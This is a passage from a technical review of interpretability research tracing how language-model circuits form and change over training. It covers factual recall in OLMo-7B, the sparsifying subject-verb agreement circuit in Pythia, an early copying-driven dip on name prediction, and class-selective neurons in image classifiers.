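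That is well supported for the period they tested, which began only once every type of head was present in the circuit. If the model first predicted names by some other method, the test would have missed it. A share of 50 per cent also leaves half the effect to heads with no known role, whose computation could have changed unnoticed. Name prediction was the only task on which the researchers measured whether the algorithm persisted, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, may behave differently.

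They also compared the sets of components for all four tasks. Circuits in larger models were more stable, though the pronoun circuit sometimes changed considerably late in training. Components entered and left the circuits at every checkpoint, even as the circuits gradually came to resemble the final one. Circuit size correlated with model size, at between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, but within a single run it could hold steady or fluctuate without a clear pattern.

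### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed a larger model, OLMo-7B, as it learned to complete 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. They examined 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the finished model, which was trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens.

Hakimi and colleagues trace the computation backwards from the predicted token, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. This method is fast enough for a model of this size, but it involves no interventions, so it does not test the resulting circuits causally. They say that activation patching across 40 checkpoints would have taken too much compute.

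A head counted as active if it appeared in enough of these circuits. Among the active heads, general heads contributed throughout the sentence, while answer-specific heads contributed only to the answers of particular facts. Over training, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Accuracy on facts about places had already reached 80 per cent by about 104 billion tokens, and accuracy on people's names by about 293 billion.

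As evidence of high turnover, the paper cites an overlap of only 0.2 between the finished model's answer-specific heads and those at the previous checkpoint. But that checkpoint came at 838 billion tokens, so more than two-thirds of the training run separates the two. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints are more informative. A general head stayed general at the next checkpoint 95 per cent of the time, whereas an answer-specific head kept its role only 48 per cent of the time and became inactive 29 per cent of the time.

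Some of this difference may come from the definitions. A head can count as answer-specific because of a single fact, so a slight change in its contribution to that fact can switch the label on or off, whereas a general head loses its label only after dropping out of many circuits. Hakimi and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the threshold did not change the overall trends, but that does not show how often an individual head would switch labels by chance.

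The MLPs looked much steadier, and most stayed general throughout. The researchers caution that each MLP contains many neurons, so changes in individual neurons could cancel out or go unseen, and that they used a much stricter threshold for MLPs than for heads.

### Agreement learned in the first 2 per cent of training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* studies a single ability, subject–verb agreement, down to the level of individual neurons in Pythia-1B and in ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Nine of the seeds come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of 45 additional Pythia runs with new starting weights and differently shuffled data.

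The prompts have a phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". They come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and a model gets a pair right if it prefers the correct verb for both prompts. At step 512, every model preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, and accuracy was below 2 per cent. Median accuracy over the ten seeds was 96.9 per cent by step 2,000 and 91.7 per cent at the end of training (step 143,000).

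The researchers also used a continuous score:

agreement gap = average of log(probability of the verb that fits the original sentence / probability of the verb that fits its partner)

The median gap was 3.35 at step 2,000 and 3.39 at the end, so the correct verb was typically about 30 times as likely as the wrong one at both points. Pythia-1B followed the same course, with 99.0 per cent accuracy at step 2,000 and 94.8 per cent at the end. Its remaining errors were on sentences like the one about the guard, where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject.

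To measure what a component contributes to the gap, the researchers defined two scores:

necessity = (normal gap − gap with the component replaced by its average) / normal gap

sufficiency = (normal gap − gap with the component's activation taken from the partner sentence) / (normal gap − gap on the partner sentence)

In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the gap is 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners. Replacing the output of one important head, L13H7 (head 7 of layer 13), with the average reduces the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 2.33/3.48, or 67 per cent. Giving the head its activation from the partner sentence moves the gap to −1.25. Its sufficiency is therefore 4.73/6.96, or 68 per cent of the effect of changing the subject itself.

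### One head takes over from two others

L13H7 had almost no part in agreement when Pythia-1B first learned it. The table gives the lower of each head's two scores.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | Below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Someone who found L13H7 in the finished model and traced it back through training would conclude that the circuit formed between steps 5,000 and 50,000, long after the model had learned agreement. The accuracy curve does not show the handover. The handover was also gradual, so it would not count as a transition even with the right measure.

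The researchers also checked which neurons pass information through which head. They measured the effect of changing a neuron, then repeated the change while holding one head's input from that position fixed:

effect routed through the head = neuron's sufficiency − its sufficiency with that route blocked

Early in training, the important neurons worked mainly through attention head L15H7. Later, many worked through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7. A neuron can keep its function through this change because it writes to the residual stream, where any head in a later layer can learn to read its output.

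The move to layer 13 might help because the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 can process what L13H7 copies, and the final circuit includes neurons that do. No neuron can process what L15H7 copies, because layer 15 is the last and Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel. The benefit of later processing cannot be a general explanation, though, because the leading head did not consistently move to earlier layers across the seeds of Pythia-410M. It changed in six of the ten seeds, moving to an earlier layer in three, moving to a later layer in two and staying in the same layer in one.

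No model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This comparison somewhat overstates the instability, because the third-ranked head may contribute very little; in Pythia-1B at step 2,000, it scored only 7 per cent. Four of the ten seeds kept the same leading head, and in one of them that head's score rose from 80 to 88 per cent.

### Fewer neurons for the same behaviour

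At the position of the subject, the researchers ranked every MLP neuron by RelP and calculated

k50 = the smallest k for which the top k neurons are at least 50 per cent necessary and at least 50 per cent sufficient

To save time, they tested only powers of two and interpolated on a logarithmic scale. If the top 16 neurons scored 40 per cent and the top 32 scored 60 per cent, k50 would be about 23.

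| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

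k50 fell in all eleven models, from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 9–58 at step 50,000. The smaller sets of neurons were mostly subsets of the larger ones. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 20 of them were among the 41 at step 50,000.

These circuits shrink during training, while the number of active heads in OLMo-7B nearly quadruples. Both can be true because the two measures differ. Hakimi and colleagues count every head that contributes noticeably to any of 160 facts, and that number can grow as heads specialise. k50 is the number of neurons needed for half of the effect on one task, so it falls if the effect becomes concentrated in a few neurons, even if many others still contribute a little.

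*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* suggests that the first circuit forms partly by chance from features that happen to be useful, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. The change resembles the cleanup phase of grokking, except that the model already gets agreement right on the test sentences before the circuit shrinks. The researchers present the scaffold as a hypothesis, and testing it would require interfering with the early circuit during training to see whether the later one still forms.

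### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the finished Pythia-1B, the researchers built a circuit small enough to describe in full. They started with 21 neurons, most of them chosen by RelP and a few by hand, and removed the three that mattered least. The circuit works as follows:

1. At the subject, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns. One of them has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that are not nouns.
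2. L13H7 copies the information to the position just before the verb. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output carries almost all of it.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the logits of the verbs. Three favour the correct form and five oppose it.

Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which gives a necessity score of 78 per cent. Swapping in activations from the partner sentence moves the gap to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency score of 83 per cent. Applying the same interventions to every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises necessity only to 83 per cent and sufficiency to 88 per cent.

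The circuit was nearly as effective on 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, with a necessity of 73 per cent and a sufficiency of 82 per cent, and it also worked with new subjects and verbs. Its sufficiency dropped to 42 per cent when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons in the last step may therefore be specific to predictions that directly follow a noun.

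The researchers don't claim this is the complete mechanism. L15H2 and neurons at the preposition still carry some of the information. They also left out the layer 0 MLP, because removing it damages the model's predictions too broadly for them to isolate its role in agreement.

### Could noise imitate reorganisation?

Suppose ten heads do the same job equally well and a search keeps five of them. If the choice depends on small errors in the scores, two searches of the same checkpoint will typically have two or three heads in common, for a Jaccard similarity of about a third. A researcher who ran the searches on two different checkpoints might conclude that most of the circuit had changed.

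Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that resampling the prompts or changing the settings often gave very different circuits for the same finished model. They tested edge attribution patching and its variants on agreement, greater-than and name prediction tasks, using GPT-2 and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Approximation was only part of the reason for the differences. When they patched each connection exactly in GPT-2 on name prediction, its effect still varied widely between prompts.

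A good safeguard would be to repeat the search at one checkpoint with resampled prompts to measure how much the results vary, then count only larger changes between checkpoints as reorganisation. The set comparisons by Tigges and colleagues have no such baseline, and they used only 70 prompts for two of their tasks, so some of the constant swapping they report could be noise. Their evidence about individual heads is safer because they scored each head's function with a separate test, which can show that a name mover has stopped copying names regardless of the search results.

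*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* avoids the problem for heads by intervening on every head directly, without gradients. L13H7's score also rises at each successive checkpoint in the table, which random error is unlikely to produce.

Its neuron counts do depend on RelP, and the researchers ran several checks on Pythia-1B. They let the gradient pass through later MLPs, which they had originally blocked. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. At step 2,000, k50 is in the hundreds, so the identity of the neurons in the early circuit depends heavily on the method. The concentration of the effect does not. The researchers measured how much of the gain from adding 1,024 neurons to the heads came from the top 16 alone:

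| Step | Score | Original ranking | Alternative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Necessity | 12% | 11% |
| 2,000 | Sufficiency | 18% | 16% |
| 143,000 | Necessity | 52% | 55% |
| 143,000 | Sufficiency | 65% | 66% |

Thresholds of 30 and 70 per cent also gave broadly the same decline as k50, which uses 50 per cent, although Pythia-1B's count at 70 per cent rose again at the end. At the final checkpoint, integrated gradients and RelP had 44 of their top 50 neurons in common, and both methods ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35.

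k50 is the size of the smallest set found using the ranking, and a smaller set may exist. If RelP ranks neurons less accurately at step 2,000 than at the end of training, the early circuit will look more diffuse than it is. Both rankings in the table use gradients, so they could share this weakness. A direct search by intervention at an early checkpoint would show whether a smaller set exists.

A lower k50 also doesn't prove that the whole circuit shrank, because k50 counts only neurons at the subject. Over the same period, L13H7 began to get some of its information about the subject's number from the preposition, and neurons just before the verb became more important, so part of the computation may have moved to other positions.

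### Loss spikes and circuit size

In two of the Pythia-410M seeds, a feature of the training curve does coincide with a change in the circuit. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for unusual runs by comparing final accuracy on four benchmarks. Of 50 runs across five model sizes, only seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410M were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training.

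k50 rebounded sharply in both seeds at the same points as the spikes, around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4. Seed 3 kept its ability to handle agreement, and its circuit had shrunk again to 30 neurons by the end. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and relearned it, but training ended before the circuit could shrink, with k50 at 255.

A late increase in k50 is not enough to identify a damaged run. Seeds 2 and 9 also had larger circuits at the end than at step 50,000, without any loss spike. What sets seeds 3 and 4 apart is which neurons their circuits contained:

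| Seed | Loss spike | Neurons shared by the circuits at steps 50,000 and 143,000, out of the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 23 of 23 |
| 9 | No | 34 of 36 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 of 12 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 of 35 |

In seeds 2 and 9, the existing circuit gained neurons, whereas in seeds 3 and 4 almost all of the circuit's neurons were replaced. Noise in the ranking is a poor explanation for this replacement, since the same method found heavily overlapping sets of neurons in the other eight seeds.

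The evidence comes from only two runs, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are too far apart to show whether the circuit or the loss changed first. A spike in the aggregate loss also affects many kinds of predictions, so other circuits may have broken at the same time. Comparing a second circuit in the same two seeds would show whether the damage was general. In seed 3, the spike in the aggregate loss was a better indicator of change in the agreement circuit than agreement accuracy, which stayed high while the model replaced all 12 neurons.

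## A task that gets worse while the loss improves

The loss can keep falling while a model gets worse at a particular task. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) found eight tasks on which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model declined over training, even though its general performance stayed high. They measured only behaviour, but in *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced a temporary decline of this kind to particular attention heads.

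Dahiya and Blondin used the name-prediction task that Tigges and colleagues tracked, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models come to assign "John" a higher probability than "Mary", but they later get nearly all such sentences right. Dahiya and Blondin argue that the models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated name. They have good evidence that copying hurts performance during the decline, but weaker evidence about what ends the decline.

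### How a trained model picks the right name

Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the fully trained GPT-2 small does it. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56. The circuit works much like the one in Pythia. Duplicate-token heads record where "John" occurred before, and S-inhibition heads use this record to steer the name-mover heads towards "Mary". The name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

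The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types. It kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The circuit is still incomplete. If it were complete, removing the same heads from it and from the whole model would have similar effects, but for some sets of heads the two logit differences ended up as much as 3.09 apart.

Heads can also suppress a name by lowering its logit directly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such head in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Copy suppression explains about 77 per cent of what this head does on ordinary web text.

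On the Mary and John sentence, the same head hurts performance because it lowers the logit for "Mary" after the name movers have raised it. In Pythia, copy suppression heads help. According to Tigges and colleagues, both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads lower the logit for the name that occurs more often.

### A preference for the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin measured forced-choice accuracy, the share of sentences in which the right name has a higher logit than the repeated one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Each name came first equally often, so the order of the names did not indicate the answer.

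In Pythia-160M, accuracy fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000 before rising to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor. Meanwhile, the model's loss on a fixed sample of its training corpus fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, 2.96 at step 3,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The floor came at step 2,000 in the 410-million-parameter model, with 29.3 per cent accuracy, and at step 1,000 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with 36.3 per cent.

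The all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the dip, because the average logit difference also became negative. It was −0.75 in Pythia-160M, which means the repeated name was typically about twice as likely as the right one. Both were unlikely, though, with average probabilities of 2.4 and 1.2 per cent. In 98.7 per cent of the sentences, the model's most likely next token was neither name, so someone reading its output would not have noticed the reversal.

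The dip recurred in nine other runs from the PolyPythia collection, with floors ranging from 14.7 to 36.3 per cent. Three of these runs changed only the order of the training data, so an unusual batch of text is an unlikely cause. At its floor, Pythia-160M also had low accuracy with new names and sentence templates (34.2 per cent) and with two-token names (7.5 per cent). The researchers also wrote 34 sentences by hand with more varied grammar, and the model scored the right name higher in only one of them.

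Ordinary circuit tracking would probably miss whatever causes the dip. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance "generally not meaningful".

### Disrupting the second mention

To find where the harmful information is, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M with activations from a matched sentence containing "Alice gave a drink to". As a check, they also used random vectors of the same size, which carry no name.

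At the other positions, which come before the second "John", the matched sentence is identical to the original, so only the random replacement can have an effect. The table gives the change in the logit difference.

| Position | Replacement | Floor | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Matched sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John" | Random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John" | Random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
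| "Mary" | Random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first "John" | Random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

At the floor, disrupting the second mention raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the right name had the higher logit on average. At the end of training, the same disruption lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333. The second mention was the only position where the effect changed sign.

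The matched and random replacements give nearly the same results, so the effect comes from losing the original activation, not from inserting "Alice". This fits a simple account in which the second "John" at first only makes the model more likely to predict "John", and the model later uses it to identify which name to avoid. But the experiment replaces the whole activation at that position, so it cannot show which information caused the harm or which heads used it.

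### Testing the copying heads

Copying alone could make the model prefer the wrong name. If a group of heads raises a name's logit by 1 for every mention, "Mary" gains 1 and "John" gains 2, so the logit difference (Mary minus John) is −1. To test whether these heads cause the dip, Dahiya and Blondin first had to find heads that push the model toward the wrong name.

Some heads will look harmful by chance on any set of prompts, so testing them on the same prompts used to choose them would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore chose the heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second, and fixed the list before measuring the effect on new prompts.

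The replacement can also bias the result. If a head's new output comes from a single sentence about Alice, that output may help only by promoting "Alice" or another competing name. The researchers instead used a control mean, the head's average output over many sentences in which no name repeats. The sentences used for the averages shared no names or templates with those in the final test.

The logit difference has a weakness too, because it can improve while an unrelated name overtakes both candidates. The researchers therefore added a stricter score that includes a third name absent from the sentence:

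three-name margin = logit of the right name − higher of the logits of the repeated name and the absent name

Suppose the logit for "Mary" changes from 5 to 3, the logit for "John" from 6 to 3.5, and the logit for "Alice", which is not in the prompt, from 4 to 4.2. The logit difference improves from −1 to −0.5, but the three-name margin falls from −1 to −1.2.

The researchers tested the three Pythia models and another 160-million-parameter model they had trained themselves. They saved checkpoints of their own model every 50 steps around the dip, which reached its lowest point at step 2,850. The last column of the table concerns a separate experiment, described below.

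| Model | Heads chosen | Control means: change in logit difference | Control means: change in margin | Name swap: change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained 160M | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | +0.115 | +0.412 |
| Pythia-160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | +0.501 | +0.972 |
| Pythia-410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | +0.226 | +0.596 |
| Pythia-1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | +0.139 | +0.212 |

Averaging out the chosen heads improved the logit difference at all four floors. The 95 per cent intervals were all above zero, though the separately trained model's began at only 0.004. On the three-name margin, the intervals for that model and for Pythia-1B included zero.

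The researchers also compared the chosen heads with 200 control sets, each with the same number of heads from the same layers, similar attention to the names and similar outputs. In Pythia-160M, replacing the chosen heads improved the logit difference by 1.092 on this experiment's prompts, while replacing any control set improved it by at most 0.056. In the separately trained model, the improvement was 0.319 for the chosen heads and 0.316 for the best control set. The harmful effect is therefore clearly specific to the chosen heads in Pythia-160M, but less clearly so in the other model.

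### Changing the name the heads read

These results show that the heads harm performance, but not that they copy names. A head might respond to repetition in general and happen to favour "John". The name-swap experiment tests this by changing the information the chosen heads receive from the first mention of the repeated name. An attention head computes a value vector at each position, which contains the information it copies if it attends there. The researchers replaced only the value vectors at the first mention, using ones from a sentence with the other name in that position, and left the second mention unchanged.

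The heads' output followed the new name. In Pythia-160M, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.3. The other models showed smaller changes in the same direction, and the three-name margin improved in every case. This is the best evidence that the heads copy a particular name, because a response to repetition alone would not switch from one name to the other.

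Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the model detects a match between the two mentions and gives the repeated name an extra boost. If so, two mentions should raise the logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. They raised it by less at all four floors, with a shortfall of 1.05 in Pythia-160M.

The model holds information about repetition during the dip. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, reports that a linear classifier could tell with 99 per cent accuracy, from the activations at the second mention, whether a name had occurred before. The classifier also scored about 89 per cent on an untrained network, which makes the result less impressive. In the later paper, removing the direction that encoded repetition strengthened the model's preference for the wrong name. A network can therefore contain the information it needs for a task without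 using it properly.

Replacing the chosen heads helped much less at later checkpoints, and in Pythia-160M the heads eventually became useful as a group. "Copying head" therefore describes what these heads did when performance on the task was lowest, and their effect depended on the rest of the network.

### A suppressing head develops later

To find out what changed as the models recovered, Dahiya and Blondin started with the fully trained models. They replaced each head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. In Pythia-160M this was L8H9. They then traced this head back through training, measuring its attention from the last word to the second "John" and how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit. A negative value for the second measurement means the output lowers the logit.

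| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The head was almost inactive when performance on the task was lowest, but strongly active one checkpoint later, as the model began to recover. In Pythia-410M, the equivalent head's attention rose from 6 to 72 per cent between steps 2,000 and 3,000, but later fell to 34 per cent. For Pythia-1B, the researchers measured attention only at the lowest point, where it was 1.4 per cent, and at the end of training, where it was 52.7 per cent.

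Tracing one head back through training can miss an earlier head with the same function, as happened with subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. This matters less here, because any earlier suppression was too weak to outweigh the copying. The researchers also tracked a larger group of suppressing heads in their own 160-million-parameter model. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the first checkpoint they tested, while the suppressing group became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

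Replacing L8H9 at the end of training reduced the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy stayed at 78 per cent. Without the equivalent head, accuracy was still 90 per cent in Pythia-410M and 99 per cent in Pythia-1B. The fully trained models therefore do not need this head or its equivalent to stay above chance.

### Moving the later weights into the early model

The researchers then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the same head at the floor and left the rest of the early model unchanged. The altered model computed the head's attention and output from its own activations.

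| Model | Floor | With the final head | End of training | Gap closed | Accuracy with the final head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 68% | 89% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 41% | 81% |

The middle columns are logit differences, and the gap is the distance from the floor to the value at the end of training. In Pythia-160M, the transplant closed 1.602 of the 4.543 gap, or 35 per cent.

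The early residual stream evidently already carried enough information in a form the final head could use.

In one control, transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed between −5 and 11 per cent of the gap, so it is unlikely that just any mature weights would have worked. In another, multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left Pythia-160M below chance, at 36 per cent accuracy, so the early head was not simply a weak version of the final one.

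Transplanting one head did not restore the whole ability. In Pythia-410M, the researchers also transplanted the eight heads that contributed most to the right name's logit, and this closed 88 per cent of the gap. The final model therefore depends on heads that promote the right name as well as on suppression.

The transplant shows that the finished head is enough to reverse the early preference, but not that the head's development caused the recovery during training. The transplanted weights came from step 143,000, whereas the recovery began around step 3,000, when the head's direct effect on the repeated name was only about a fifth as strong. Many other components also changed during those steps. A closer test would be to transplant the head's weights from step 3,000, or to freeze the head at its early weights while the rest of the network kept training. If accuracy stayed below chance for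 longer with the head frozen, that would be good evidence that the head helped end the dip.

### Other models and tasks

The evidence from other model families is more limited because the researchers ran fewer tests on them. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, the average logit difference was −1.48 and −1.74 at step 1,500. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name raised these differences by 1.12 and 1.47. Replacing the head that would later become the main suppressor had almost no effect. By the end of training, both replacements made performance worse. The order of events matches Pythia's, but the researchers did not run the name-swap experiment that would show whether the early harm comes from copying.

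The OLMo-1B comparison covers only two checkpoints, step 1,000 and the end of training. At step 1,000, accuracy was 43.7 per cent, and disrupting the second mention raised the logit difference only slightly, from −0.220 to −0.175. At the end of training, the same change lowered it by 5.1. The effect changes sign, as in Pythia, but the early effect is small, and two checkpoints are too few to show whether accuracy first declined.

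A similar reversal occurs in the Greater-Than task. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", the researchers replaced the activations at "23" with those from a sentence that had a different starting year. At step 1,000, this improved the score by 0.08 in Pythia-160M, 0.10 in Pythia-410M and 0.32 in Pythia-1B. By the end of training, the same replacement reduced the score by about 0.7 in all three.

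The late effect is unsurprising, because a model that uses the starting year will do badly when given the wrong one. The early improvement may occur because early copying does harm here too. At the second "17", an induction head would predict "23", but a valid ending must be above 23. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to have identified the mechanism. Pythia-410M was already above chance at step 1,000, with 55 per cent accuracy, so the effect of an activation can reverse even when accuracy does not dip below chance.

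The dip was deeper in factual recall. Each prompt states the capital of one country and then of another, and the model must then give the first capital again. Accuracy fell from 57 per cent at step 512 to 8 per cent at step 3,000, then rose to 92 per cent. An attention head that later suppressed the wrong answer had almost no effect during the dip. On subject–verb agreement, by contrast, replacing the activation at the misleading noun had a small positive effect throughout training.

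### Why copying might come first

How copy suppression works suggests one explanation. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied responds when earlier layers predict a token from the context. Before a model learns to copy, such a head has little to suppress, so training does little to develop one. Dahiya and Blondin consider this possible but do not test it, and McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why these heads form.

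The order could also come from the training data. In ordinary text, a recently mentioned word is often a good guess for the next word, while sentences that require the model to avoid the repeated name are presumably rarer. Dahiya and Blondin trained several small models from scratch to explore this.

One experiment replaced some of the ordinary training text with Mary-and-John sentences and tested the models on new names. With 5 or 15 per cent of the text replaced, accuracy dipped below chance and then recovered to about 90 per cent in all three seeds. With 30 per cent there was no such dip, and without any added sentences the model never learned the task, so the frequency of the examples evidently matters. But accuracy in the main runs fell only to 46 and 47 per cent on 300 prompts, and random variation would often produce a shortfall of 3 points, so these dips are much less convincing than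 the one in Pythia.

A simpler experiment used sequences of three symbols. The right answer was the last symbol in 90 to 98 per cent of them, and the middle symbol in the rest, where the first and last symbols matched. All ten runs fell below chance on these rare cases, and in nine of them disrupting the repeated symbol changed from helpful to harmful. The task makes the dip almost inevitable, since a model that has learned only the common rule will get every rare case wrong. The experiment shows that a common rule with rare exceptions is enough to produce both the dip and the reversal, but not that this happened in Pythia.

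Two models trained only on ordinary web text also came to favour the repeated name slightly, with average logit differences of about −0.26 at their lowest. Neither developed Pythia's strong preference for the right name. The early harm can therefore arise without special training examples, but we cannot use these two models to explain the recovery.

Dahiya and Blondin say that separating the two explanations would require changing the data or intervening on copying during training. One could, for example, clamp the copying heads' behaviour from the first step, as Singh and colleagues did with parts of the induction circuit. If suppression develops only once there is copying to suppress, it should then appear earlier than usual.

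## Neurons and features followed through training

In Pythia-160M, the heads that copied the wrong name early in training became useful by the end. A component's behavior at one checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to its role at another. Researchers found a similar problem in image classifiers with class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class of picture, such as dogs, than to the rest. Removing these neurons from a trained network often does little harm and sometimes improves its accuracy, even though they seem easy to explain.

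### Training without class-selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured a neuron's preference with

selectivity index = (response to the favourite class − response to the other classes) / (sum of the two responses)

Each response is an average over many images. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 2/4, or 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

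To find out whether networks need to learn selectivity at all, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective, much as researchers later did with BERT's attention to syntax:

training loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity index

A negative α suppresses selectivity. They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting. In ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, an α of −1 cut the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet dataset from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. An α of −3 cut the index to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. On the CIFAR10 dataset, a similar network could lose more than half of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried.

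A network could remain selective despite the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew.

### A burst of selectivity in the first epoch

If networks do as well or better with less selectivity, it is unclear why they learn so much of it. For *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues trained ten copies of the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed the selectivity index after each epoch. Selectivity jumped during the first epoch in all four blocks of layers. It fell back within about five epochs in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

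They then removed neurons at various points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third blocks, removing selective neurons first did more damage in the early epochs than later, while removing neurons in random order did about the same damage throughout. But random removal did more damage than selective removal at every epoch in the first three blocks. So even during the burst, the selective neurons in those blocks mattered less than typical ones.

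The researchers also penalised selectivity in the first three blocks, with an α of −20. Accuracy was lower if the penalty applied from the start of training, but hardly changed if it began after one to five epochs. They conclude that the early burst is critical to successful training.

That seems too strong. A network given the penalty for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, so it could learn the task without the burst. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs also did harm, which suggests that strongly raising or lowering selectivity disturbs a network at this stage.

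The proposed explanation for the burst is more tentative. Early in training, the first and last blocks represent images in similar ways, so the later layers may use crude class information directly from the earlier ones. Once the network learns better solutions, this shortcut becomes unnecessary.

### Remnants of training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use class-selective neurons to warn that a structure in a finished model may be a remnant of training that contributes little to the model's decisions. Researchers should therefore test a component's supposed role at several checkpoints and in runs with different seeds or data. If a different neuron has the role in every run, a claim about one particular neuron applies only to that run. The agreement circuit in Pythia shed most of its early neurons, which is a similar reason for caution.

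Their claim that selective neurons damage performance goes beyond the evidence. Suppressing selectivity improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but made little difference on CIFAR10. Throughout training, removing selective neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 did more harm than removing random ones, so the selective neurons there are not remnants.

The same example can support the opposite view, that interventions on a finished model are enough to explain it. When Ranadive and colleagues removed neurons from the fully trained ResNet-50, they found that selective neurons in the first three blocks mattered less than random ones. That result is reason enough not to explain the network's decisions by those neurons, and obtaining it requires no early checkpoints. The training history shows how the neurons formed, which is a separate question from what they do in the trained network.

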